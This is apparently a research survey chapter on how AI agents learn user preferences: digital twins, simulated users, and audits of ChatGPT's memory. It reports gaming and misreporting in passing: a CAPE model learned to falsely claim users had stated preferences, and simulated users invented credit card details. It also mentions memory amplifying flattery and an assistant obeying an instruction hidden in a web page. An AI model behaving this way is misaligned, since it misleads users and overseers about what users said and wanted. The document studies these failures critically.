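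Dong and colleagues looked at individual users, including eight from PersonalLLM. The majority's choice matched one of these eight users' preferences 93% of the time and another's only 33%. An agent would have matched the second user twice as often by always choosing what the majority rejected. A reward model trained on everyone failed for this user, a separate one for this user did not, and the shared model with the best average helped only partly. Pooling everyone's judgments also failed with real people in Blair and colleagues' apple-farm study.

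Dong and colleagues concluded that variational preference learning could adapt to new users from little data but failed on fairness to minorities, as did group preference optimization. The methods that did protect minorities needed a lot of data from each person, so neither kind of method serves a new user with unusual preferences well.

CAPE's published results are averages over users, so they do not measure how well it serves the least typical ones. Bose and colleagues also removed preferences held by fewer than three users because there were too few cases to analyse reliably, but the rarest preferences are the hardest to predict from other people's profiles. Even common patterns can be wrong for an individual. In the earlier example, someone who dislikes a conversational tone because they want a bare list of steps would still have a predicted 72% chance of wanting formal definitions.

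An agent that knows nothing about a user's choices may rely on age, sex or occupation. If 70% of a group prefers direct flights, assuming that everyone in it does is wrong for the other 30%, and collecting more data about the group won't help them. In persona prompting, a model receives a short description of a person and predicts what they would like. Zollo and colleagues tried this with 1,000 descriptions and compared the results with 1,000 of their own simulated users.

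| | Users built from reward models | Users described in a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where one answer was most users' favourite | about 50% | nearly 90% |
| Prompts where at least five answers were somebody's favourite | about 60% | about 30% |

Both groups are artificial, so the figures don't measure how much real people disagree. They do suggest that a model given short descriptions predicts much the same taste for everyone, which is also a risk for digital twins built from demographic details. Poddar and colleagues use no such details and infer the hidden variable only from a person's comparisons. Two people of the same age and occupation can then more easily get different predictions, although a method can still learn a group's habits indirectly. Bose and colleagues warn that the patterns their system learns from a population could carry social biases.

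Some remedies are design choices. Dong and colleagues want researchers to treat protecting minority preferences as a separate criterion, which means publishing accuracy for individual users as well as the average. A developer could also start with a shared model and give more weight to a user's own choices as they accumulate. An agent could reserve some probability for a user who resembles nobody in its data, much as the GOOD method reserves some for an unspecified goal. If the user's replies then fit none of the known patterns, the agent would have a reason to stop relying on other people's preferences and ask the user instead.

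### Profiles that users can read and correct

An unusual user could skip this slow accumulation of evidence by telling the agent that it is wrong. Bose and colleagues recommend that systems disclose when they have inferred a preference and let users correct it. That is difficult in PReF because its qualities are unnamed, and users can't sensibly edit a weight without knowing what it measures.

In experiments with moral dilemmas and films, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that limiting the system to its ten named, readable qualities made it more accurate than using random combinations of features, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films.

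| Type of correction | Further gain, dilemmas | Further gain, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | 4.5 points | none |
| Move it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love" | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, which is also when an agent relies most on other people's data. But people's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. For films, they clearly preferred the summaries that reflected what they had kept or removed, although these corrections had not improved the predictions. An agent should therefore check an edited profile against the user's later choices as well as asking the user whether it looks right.

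CLIPR, the system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), stores the user's profile as a short list of rules in plain English. It asks the user a few questions and writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". The rules come from the user's own words, so other people's preferences don't affect them. The user accepts or rejects each decision the agent makes. If accuracy drops unexpectedly, CLIPR may ask another question and propose a revised rule. It adopts the revision only if the new list does at least as well on decisions the user has already judged.

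Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR on choices in a kitchen, alongside GATE and the earlier single-step method CIPHER. In situations like those used for the questions, CLIPR chose what the person wanted 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for CIPHER. In unfamiliar situations the figures were 87.3%, 85.3% and 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not statistically significant. Some of CLIPR's advantage may have come from its follow-up questions, which GATE did not ask. Nearly all participants (96.7%) agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, though the film study is a reason not to rely on that figure alone.

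Hyk and Saisubramanian also started CLIPR with rules that were the opposite of what a simulated user wanted. Feedback improved CLIPR's accuracy significantly in all three sets of tasks. An atypical user could also start with wrong rules if their profile were borrowed from the majority. In another test, the simulated user gave deliberately misleading replies, and CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 revisions it had drafted in response. The check that rejected them could also delay a correction from someone whose tastes have really changed, because a rule that fits their new preference may do worse on their old decisions. CLIPR assumes that preferences stay stable while the agent is in use.

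## Predicting a person's answers by simulation: the 1,000-person study

An agent with a detailed enough account of a person could ask a digital twin, a simulation of that person, what they would say, without needing a list of their preferences. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults and compared the twins' answers with the people's own. They first used GPT-4o and added Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study. The figures below are for Opus 5.5 unless otherwise stated.

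### Two hours with an AI interviewer

A recruitment firm found participants who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an interviewer they knew was an AI. For the interviews, the researchers shortened a script from the American Voices Project, a large series of interviews about life in the United States. They chose a script written by people outside their team so that its questions would not favour the later tests. It begins by asking for the person's life story, then covers family, work, politics, policing, health, money and hopes for the future.

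The interviewer read out 99 scripted questions. After each reply, GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. If someone said they were born in New Hampshire and had enjoyed nature there, it might ask about a favourite trail, but if someone said they were a dentist, it moved on. GPT-4o worked from the most recent part of the transcript and its own running notes, because models handled very long prompts less reliably. It asked about 82 follow-up questions per interview, and participants spoke about 6,500 words.

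Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and took a 44-item test of the Big Five personality traits. They played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to share with another participant, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

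### Five twins for each person

Each twin is a prompt containing material about the person, up to four questions, and an instruction for the model to answer exactly as this person would. The researchers made five versions, each with different material.

The researchers also had to make sure that the twins were not just copying answers. They compared every interview question with every GSS question, 54,694 pairs, and dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated something in the interview script, such as the one on marital status, which left 150 questions. When a twin had the person's survey answers, the researchers removed the ones it was about to predict.

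| What the twin had | GSS answers matched, GPT-4o | GSS answers matched, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology, party, race, gender and age | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would match 59.3% of their answers, so the twins given only demographics or a self-description did about as well as a program with no information about the individual.

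The newer model added roughly four points to every version, but with both models the interview added about nine points over demographics, so the better model did not make up for missing information about the person. Learning from other participants' replies to the same questions, a form of inference from similar people, helped somewhat. A model trained this way reached 72.6% with demographics and survey answers, and a language model trained this way with the interviews as well reached 75.2%.

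Much of the interview was unnecessary. The twins matched 67.1% of answers when given a random fifth of the transcript. They matched 68.7% when given a bullet-point summary, so the facts mattered more than the person's way of speaking. In a check on 200 participants, the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about three more in ten. For example, someone who has been on disability for 17 years is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. The transcripts contained or implied the answers to 70% of questions about facts and past behaviour, but only about a quarter of those about political and moral views.

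### Normalised accuracy

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it would be unreasonable to expect a twin to match all of them. Park and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the twin matches / share that the person repeats

If a twin matches 68% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the score is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The study became known for a score of about this size, and *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) quotes 85% for the first version. The current version, which leaves out the near-duplicate questions, gives 0.83 for GPT-4o with the interview, 0.88 for Opus 5.5, and 0.92 for Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers.

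These scores sound better than they are, because a useless twin would not score 0. Giving everyone the most common answer already earns about 0.593 / 0.795 = 0.75. A more informative figure is how far a twin gets from that baseline towards the person's own consistency:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

On this measure, the best twin scores two thirds, the interview twin one half and the demographic twin 5%. Their normalised scores are much closer together, at 0.92, 0.88 and 0.77.

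A score of 1 doesn't mean a perfect match either. An undecided person who answers "yes" at random 80% of the time will agree with their own earlier answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A twin that always answers "yes" will match them 80% of the time and score 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18, although it misses their indecision completely. On the Big Five test, the best twins had a normalised score of 1.00 even though their average correlation with the participants' traits was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the participants' own retest. This is probably because averaging each person's ratio gives a lot of weight to people whose own answers were inconsistent.

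### Where more information didn't help

In the economic games, nothing people had said about themselves improved the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average and the demographic twins by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins tended to choose what would earn them the most money, and people did so less often. Opus 5.5 found nothing in the transcripts that stated how a person would play, and some basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases.

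The twins also exaggerated how strongly people react. In the five experiments, which tested, for example, whether people blame someone more for intentional harm, the median effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic twins and 4.9 times too large with the best twins. In one experiment, a dehumanizing description of a stranger did not clearly change participants' willingness to harm that person for money, but the demographic twins showed a significant effect.

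### Differences between groups

An average can hide poor predictions for some groups. Park and colleagues measured the gap in GSS accuracy between the groups the twins predicted best and worst. The last column gives the corresponding gap in how often people repeated their own answers.

| Groups compared by | Demographic twin | Interview twin | Interview and survey twin | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
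| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

With the interview and survey answers together, the gaps in prediction accuracy by ideology, education and income shrank to about the size of the retest gaps or below. Some groups repeat their own answers less consistently, which makes them harder for any method to predict. The gap by race was wider with interviews than with demographics alone, and the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points with the fullest information. Gaps by gender stayed below one point.

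Demographic twins were also too typical of their group. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.57 among demographic twins and 0.38 among the best twins. A conservative who supports stricter gun laws is therefore more likely than most to have a twin that gives wrong answers. Demographic twins' answers had 70% of the spread of people's real answers, and the best twins' answers had 87%. Across eight such distortions, the extra information closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic twins and people, but the calculating behaviour in the economic games didn't change.

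### High agreement with little knowledge of the individual

Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset to test twins on a larger scale. Over several weeks, 2,058 Americans each spent almost two and a half hours answering about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. When participants repeated some of the tasks, they agreed with themselves 81.7% of the time. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins' accuracy was 71.7%, which is 87.7% of that retest figure, but as a group they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people.

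Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Correlation is calculated across people for each question, and measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

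The two can differ completely. Suppose four travellers rate how much they mind a layover on a scale from 1 to 7, and three sets of twins predict their ratings.

| | Ratings | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The travellers | 4, 5, 5, 6 | | |
| Twins that all answer alike | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.92 | None |
| Twins that are always one point too high | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Twins that reverse the order | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 0.83 | −1 |

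The most accurate twins don't show who minds layovers more. An agent with one direct ticket to give away would do best using the twins whose predictions are always one point too high, even though they are only as accurate as the twins that would lead it to give the ticket to the wrong person.

The real results looked most like the twins that all answer alike.

| What the twin had | Accuracy | Correlation |
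|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the language model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers already score 0.629 because most of them land near the right part of the scale. Predictions based on the 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than those based on 14 demographic facts. The 500 answers raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

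Park and colleagues report much higher correlations for personality because they calculated each correlation across one person's five traits. Most people score higher for agreeableness than for neuroticism, so if a twin reproduces this pattern, its scores will correlate with nearly everyone's. The demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 on this measure, but their average error was the same as that from giving everyone the sample's average scores.

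On the GSS, the best twins matched their own person on 73% of answers, compared with 64% for a twin with no personal information, so they had learned something about the individual. The most likely reason the studies' results differ is how closely the material given to the twins related to the questions. Someone's views on religion and politics are good predictors of their other views on those subjects, but personality scores and reasoning tests do little to predict whether someone will share a particular article. The results from the economic games also fit this explanation, since the interviews covered almost nothing like the games. The explanation isn't certain, because the studies also used different models and scoring.

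Park and colleagues conclude that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting if the task is about exercise. For the same reason, an agent that books flights would probably learn more from ten of a user's past bookings than from a two-hour interview about their life.

More relevant material did help in a European study of retirement. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared twins given seven demographic facts with twins also given about 175 of the person's answers on health, work, finances and family. The twins with only demographic facts stayed close to the average, answered too many finance questions correctly, and rarely said "don't know", though real people often did. The additional answers reduced these faults but didn't remove them. A pension agent that used such a twin would overestimate how much its customer understood, and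 might leave out an explanation the customer needed.

### Simulated users drift from their goals

Most of the simulated users that test or train agents have to pursue the goal they were given, but they are not meant to match a particular person. The results for CoShop, CAPE and STaR-GATE depend on such users, and GOOD used similar role-play to rank goals.

Simulated users often fail to keep to the goals they are given. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested simulated customers on travel bookings and on customer service for airlines and shops. They divided each goal into parts, such as booking a flight, getting an aisle seat or revealing little personal information. After every turn, a language model checked whether the simulated user was keeping to these parts. Simulated users running on open models with up to 72 billion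 parameters had failure rates of 10% to 40%.

The researchers also read about 50 conversations to see what went wrong. In a third of the failures, the simulated user forgot or confused part of its goal, for instance by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In 23% it contradicted its instructions, for example by making up credit card details it hadn't been given to complete a booking. In 21% it ended the conversation too early or never ended it. Reminding the simulated user of its progress before each reply raised its success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points, and training raised it by up to 14.1. The models tested are now old, and current ones may drift from their goals less.

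Drift makes an agent look worse than it is and can change which agent looks best. If a simulated user has a 3% chance of losing its goal in each turn, it will lose it in about 6% of two-turn conversations and 26% of ten-turn ones. An agent that has longer conversations because it asks careful questions would then score worse than one that guesses quickly, even if real users would be happier with it. Comparisons between agents are therefore safest when their conversations are about equally long.

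Training an agent on simulated users is riskier than testing it on them, because the agent adapts to whatever earns a reward. If the simulated customer accepts store credit when its goal was a refund, and the agent is rewarded for closing the case, the agent learns to offer store credit. A related problem occurred in CAPE, where a model learned to claim that users had already mentioned a preference.

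### Simulated users based on real records

Some researchers start from real people's records instead of inventing users. Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026), in *SimInter*, used conversations in which people had asked one another for film recommendations. For each of 300 people, they calculated statistics such as how often the person accepted a suggestion. To add traits that these statistics leave out, such as how picky a person is, they had one language model interview another that played the person, rather than interviewing the real people.

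A third model checked the interview against the person's records and flagged invented experiences, stereotypes and contradictions. In one case, the simulated person claimed to have enjoyed *Blue Streak*, a film the real person had said they hadn't seen. The system removed the passages with the most serious problems, then extracted six traits from the rest of the interview and added them to the profile.

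With these profiles, simulated users talked about a wider range of film qualities, such as pacing or choreography. A measure of this variety rose from 0.86 to 1.62, and the share of simulated users who showed no variety fell from 41% to 5%. But they mentioned a narrower range of films. Human annotators found that the interview at least partly supported 94.3% of the added claims, but a model had made up the interview. Shahabi and colleagues note that their results do not establish that the simulated users have the preferences of the individuals they are based on.

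Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mirroring Users*, trained small models on people's recorded choices in eight areas, including films, books and news. In early tests, this made the models better at picking the item the person had actually chosen, though larger models without the training still did better on news. Most records did not include the options the person had turned down, so the researchers had to construct lists of alternatives. They also had language models write the reasoning behind each choice, so the data, as in SimInter, combined real behaviour with invented reasons.

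Simulated users are useful for finding an agent's faults. An agent that can't cope with a simulated user who is picky about pacing will probably struggle with a real one. Showing that an agent satisfies real people still requires evidence from real people, which experiments that used only simulated users, such as CAPE's, don't provide.

### Should a twin act for its person?

A twin that predicts its person well enough could make choices for them. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes this for work and politics. Developers would keep retraining a language model on one person's emails, notes and conversations until it had the same values and preferences as that person. The person would decide what was worth doing, and the twin would do it and supervise other agents.

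The twin would ask whenever it was unsure and learn permanently from the answer. It would ask often at first, and later only a few hard questions a day. Branwen also expects the twin to be safer than a general assistant. An assistant that serves everyone may follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page because some user might want that done, but a twin of one person would have no reason to email that person's passwords to a stranger. These are still predictions. Branwen was exploring a first prototype in the summer of 2026 and has founded a company to develop the idea.

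In politics, a twin could take part in far more decisions than its person has time for, and ask the person only about the ones it is unsure of. Branwen suggests that a model of the US Congress could simulate a debate among hundreds of members within minutes, or that the members' official twins could hold an emergency debate at 4 a.m. while the members slept.

One objection is that predicting someone would agree to something doesn't mean they have agreed. A neighbour who is sure you would lend them your car still needs to ask before taking it, because you can refuse for no reason at all. An agent that is 95% sure its user would accept a non-refundable ticket has strong evidence of what the user wants, but that evidence doesn't give it permission to spend the user's money.

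A prediction also can't replace a person's decision, because people change their minds. The participants in the 1,000-person study changed about one GSS answer in five within two weeks. Normalised accuracy treats these changes as noise, which makes sense for measuring a twin, but they matter when there is a decision to make. If someone would have accepted a job offer in June but refuses it in July, a twin built from a June interview would wrongly accept it.

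Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a more forgiving test for twins, which is whether a twin's answers vary over time as the person's own answers might have. This is a sensible goal for a simulation. But if a person would accept an offer seven times in ten, a twin that does the same has only reproduced their uncertainty, and somebody still has to decide whether to accept this particular offer.

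Branwen answers such worries by saying that the twin asks when it is in doubt, and that a person can trust a sufficiently faithful twin as much as they trust themselves. But a twin that is confidently mistaken will not ask, which is also the weakness of the off-switch argument. And current twins are far from faithful enough to be trusted that much, especially on subjects that their material doesn't cover.

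A better defence is that people already let others act for them. They set up standing orders, give a relative power of attorney or let an assistant use the company card. The authority to act comes from permission given beforehand, and a good prediction only helps the other person use it well. Brunet's "delegate", a partial copy of a person with one task and a limited lifespan, would work the same way. Someone could let a twin reorder groceries or decline meetings for a month, then review what it did.

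Such permission is more convincing when the person can foresee the kind of choice involved and undo a bad one. Grocery purchases easily meet both conditions, unlike an operation or a marriage. Votes are a special case because the twins' errors would not simply cancel out. The attitudes of even the best twins in the 1,000-person study followed ideology more closely than people's did, so an assembly of twins would probably be more divided along party lines than the voters it represented.

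The study's consent terms were narrower than anything in these proposals. Participants agreed to let researchers model how they might behave, but only for academic purposes, and for 25 years they can ask for their data to be removed. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, but under those terms it may not use the participants' interviews or digital twins.

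## What a deployed assistant records: an audit of ChatGPT's memory

Unlike the participants in the 1,000-person study, people who talk to an assistant such as ChatGPT reveal information about themselves in passing. The assistant saves some of it in its memory, a set of notes about the user that it keeps between conversations. OpenAI runs such a memory for hundreds of millions of people, so errors that would matter little in a small trial can affect many answers.

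### From a remark to a note

A language model retains nothing from past conversations, so a program has to store anything the assistant will use later and put it back into the model's prompt. ChatGPT's first memory, launched in April 2024, did this with short notes, called saved memories, that the model wrote during a conversation. These notes stay in a list separate from the chats until someone deletes them. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a newer system, explains that saved memories depended on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July".

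An assistant can also refer to past chats without a fixed list of notes. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may or may not use the earlier remark, so OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember. What ChatGPT draws from past chats can also change over time as it revises what it treats as useful.

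Either way, the program has to select which information to use. Gemini 3 can process a million tokens at once, but Google says one person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Its software therefore selects and condenses the information that seems relevant to a request, a step Google calls context packing. The software can still miss a correct note that would have helped, or include an irrelevant one that distorts the answer.

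### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at the end of 2026

ChatGPT's memory now relies mainly on a background process OpenAI calls dreaming, which reads across many conversations and keeps a summary of the user up to date. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 to supplement the saved notes, and the 2026 version can work without them. Some users can still switch back to the saved notes. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

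Gemini's memory uses past chats to generate what Google calls personalised insights, and separately keeps any instructions the user gives it. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a memory summary that users can read, correct and delete. It is officially for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the country.

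Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, replacing a summary that the system rewrote every 24 hours with separate notes by topic. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves these notes during the conversation, so a changed deadline is available in the next chat. Claude can also search past chats on paid plans. Each project has its own memory, which keeps notes about one client out of work for another.

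All three assistants store or use information without waiting for a request. They differ more in how they treat sensitive subjects and deleted chats.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, religion and similar subjects | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | Gemini may use them if the user mentions them | Left out unless the user opts in |
| Effect of deleting a chat | May leave a saved memory made from it | Stops Gemini from using that chat to personalise | Leaves the notes made from it |

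Claude also refuses to store some things even on request, including government ID numbers and immigration status.

Users can move their stored memories when they change assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for listing everything the old assistant has stored, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The user pastes the result into Claude, which extracts the information it identifies as important and may drop personal details unrelated to work. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced in March that Gemini offers a similar import and also accepts a file of complete past conversations. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that both features reached the United Kingdom in April.

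A pasted list is complete only if the old assistant reports everything in its memory. It also leaves out the original conversations, so the new assistant can't check a doubtful note against what the user said. Importing the full chat history avoids that problem, but the user has to hand over far more information.

### Eighty donated histories

The companies' pages describe what memory is meant to do. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT's memory had actually stored. They analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had obtained copies of their data under European data-protection law and donated them for research.

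ChatGPT used an internal tool called "bio" to write notes, and the exported files recorded each use. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation messages, then traced each one back to the note and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 each. The notes came from 1,058 conversations, in which roughly one user message in eleven led to a note.

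To see who had initiated each memory, Dash and colleagues searched the preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". They found such words in only 84 cases, or 4%, and attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT. The search would miss a request such as "from now on, answer in German", but missed requests would have to outnumber the detected ones many times over to change the result. The finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that the system relied on strong cues.

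People may still welcome a note they did not request. A vegetarian who mentions their diet while asking for a recipe probably hopes not to repeat it. OpenAI's documentation also stated at the time that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. The researchers did not ask people which notes they would have rejected, so the 96% measures only the share that ChatGPT saved on its own initiative.

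### What the notes contained

GPT-4o labelled the notes using the legal definitions of personal data. It found personal data in 28% of them and the specially protected kinds, such as health or religion, in 7%. Names appeared in 41% of the notes with personal data. Health was the most common protected subject, and 35% of participants had at least one note about it. However, OpenAI's documentation said the company had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked.

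As a check, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 English notes. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average. The 74% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because most notes contain no personal data. If the researchers had found personal data in 28% of notes, a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them on that label 72% of the time. The 28% is best read as a rough estimate, and the published agreement figure does not show whether GPT-4o found too much personal data or too little.

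A second set of labels covered the user's state of mind, and the model's labels matched the researchers' 93% of the time. The model found psychological information in 52% of the notes, including one that said the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Desires were by far the most common category, present in 73% of the psychological notes. The researchers define desires to include preferences and goals, which an assistant needs to know to serve someone well. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological notes, or about 7% of all notes, so the memory was mostly less intimate than the 52% figure suggests.

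### How closely the notes followed the conversations

The paper's most favourable result, that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said, is based on shared words. For each memory, the researchers calculated what fraction of its words also occurred in the user's history, including earlier memories. The average was 84%, but it was 47% when they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it.

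Shared words are weak evidence that a note is right. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." Of the note's three words, only "Nirvana" is in the request, but "user" and "likes" would appear in almost any collection of earlier notes. This doubtful note could therefore get a perfect score for word overlap when compared with the full history.

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each note followed from the conversation, which is a better test.

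| GPT-4o's judgment, given the full history | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Stated directly, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with nearly all. On these figures, a typical participant with notes had about three that were weakly supported or worse. Some of those notes were probably correct, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. In one case it found no support for a user's name, but the user had attached a file when asking for a cover letter. GPT-4o could also have rated a mistaken note as supported because an earlier mistaken note agreed with it.

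The participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Nearly three quarters were men, and almost all lived in the United States or western Europe. They had used the older system of saved notes, so the percentages may not hold for the summaries that have since replaced it.

### Health notes in four other countries

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) is a larger study that covers some of the people missing from that sample. It analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories of 766 of these users contained 7,051 memory entries, again from the older system. The researchers searched for requests more broadly than the first audit did, covering several languages and allowing for misspellings, but found one before only 4.6% of entries.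 This is almost the same as the first audit's result.

Their health figures are harder to interpret because they contradict each other. The open model Llama 3.3 70B labelled 41% of the entries as health disclosures, but it also gave 82% of all entries the lowest risk score, which the instructions reserved for text with no personal health data. The 41% is probably inflated by a category for age, gender and occupation, which made up 62% of the supposed disclosures. Symptoms, stigmatised conditions, named clinics or doctors, and patient identifiers account for 515 entries, or about 7% of all entries. That is fairly close to the first audit, in which roughly 4% of notes concerned health.

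Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing complaints into permanent traits and disproportionately keeps the riskiest ones. Their data support the first claim better than the second. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and the share of high-risk items was 3.6% in both. ChatGPT apparently filtered out most temporary symptoms, but the way it recorded the rest is a problem. One example, with details altered for privacy, describes a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough" and an evening fever. A doctor would date such an observation. Without a date, the note can keep affecting answers long after the cough has gone.

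The labelling model also had instructions to assume that a symptom belonged to the user unless the user said otherwise. It could therefore treat a parent's question about a child's rash as a disclosure about the parent's own health. An assistant that makes the same assumption will record the child's rash as the parent's.

### Does memory improve the answers?

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory by checking whether the assistant recalls facts about the user, follows their preferences and accounts for the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's scores.

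| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements in one year, but the newer system still fell short on more than a quarter of the preference test. The TellOnce experiments showed that recalling a preference and acting on it are separate abilities.

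Some of the failures come from notes that were correct when ChatGPT wrote them but are now out of date. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned from Singapore asks for take-out that is still open that night, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore. Dreaming is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement about a past trip once July is over. This works when the end date is known, but many changes, such as losing interest in a hobby or separating from a partner, have no set date. The assistant has to infer them from what the user does or stops doing.

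Google acknowledges this weakness in its own product. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, a post about connecting Gemini to Gmail, Photos and other apps, Woodward (2026) warns that Gemini may mishandle divorces and other changes in relationships. It may also connect unrelated subjects, which Woodward calls over-personalization. In one example, Gemini infers from hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course that they love golf, when they go only because their son plays. More photos of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because each fits both explanations, as the choices in the Deep Value Benchmark did.

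OpenAI's three published aims do not include leaving out irrelevant memories. An assistant could do well on recall and preferences and still mention a user's camera equipment in answers where it is irrelevant. A wrongly applied memory can be worse for the user than none. A user who gets a generic list of restaurants may respond by saying what they want, but a tailored list looks as if the assistant has already taken that into account.

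Flattery is a related risk. Dash and colleagues warn that an assistant that keeps adapting to a user's stated beliefs could enclose them in a conversational filter bubble, and that memory may worsen language models' known tendency to agree with users. In one note, ChatGPT recorded that the user relied heavily on its advice because they had limited access to doctors and little money. An assistant could use that note to be especially careful about medical claims, or to offer the reassurance the user seems to want. The audit examined the notes but not the answers that followed, so it doesn't show which happened.

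### How one wrong note spreads

A mistake saved as a note can affect any later answer for which the software retrieves it, while a mistake in an ordinary chat usually ends with the chat. If 9% of notes are weakly supported or worse, as in the audit, and these are scattered at random, an answer that draws on ten notes has a 61% chance of including at least one of them. Most will do no harm, since a wrong guess about a user's taste in music, for example, rarely matters to a tax question.

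Notes can also influence actions the user doesn't see. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, for instance by adding a location or a diet to a search for restaurants. If the diet is wrong, the search can miss suitable restaurants, and the user has no reason to suspect it. When Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating tasks, runs in the cloud, it shares Claude's memory, so an error from a casual chat can reappear in work done for someone else.

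The traveller's later bookings may then seem to confirm the note. Suppose that after the Lisbon traveller's one past booking, the assistant stores "prefers direct flights" and from then on shows only direct flights. The traveller will book a direct flight whatever they prefer, so the booking provides no new information about their preferences. An assistant that treated it as a free choice would raise its probability for "quickest" from 0.63 to 0.87. After a few more trips it would be almost certain of "quickest", even though only the first booking was real evidence.

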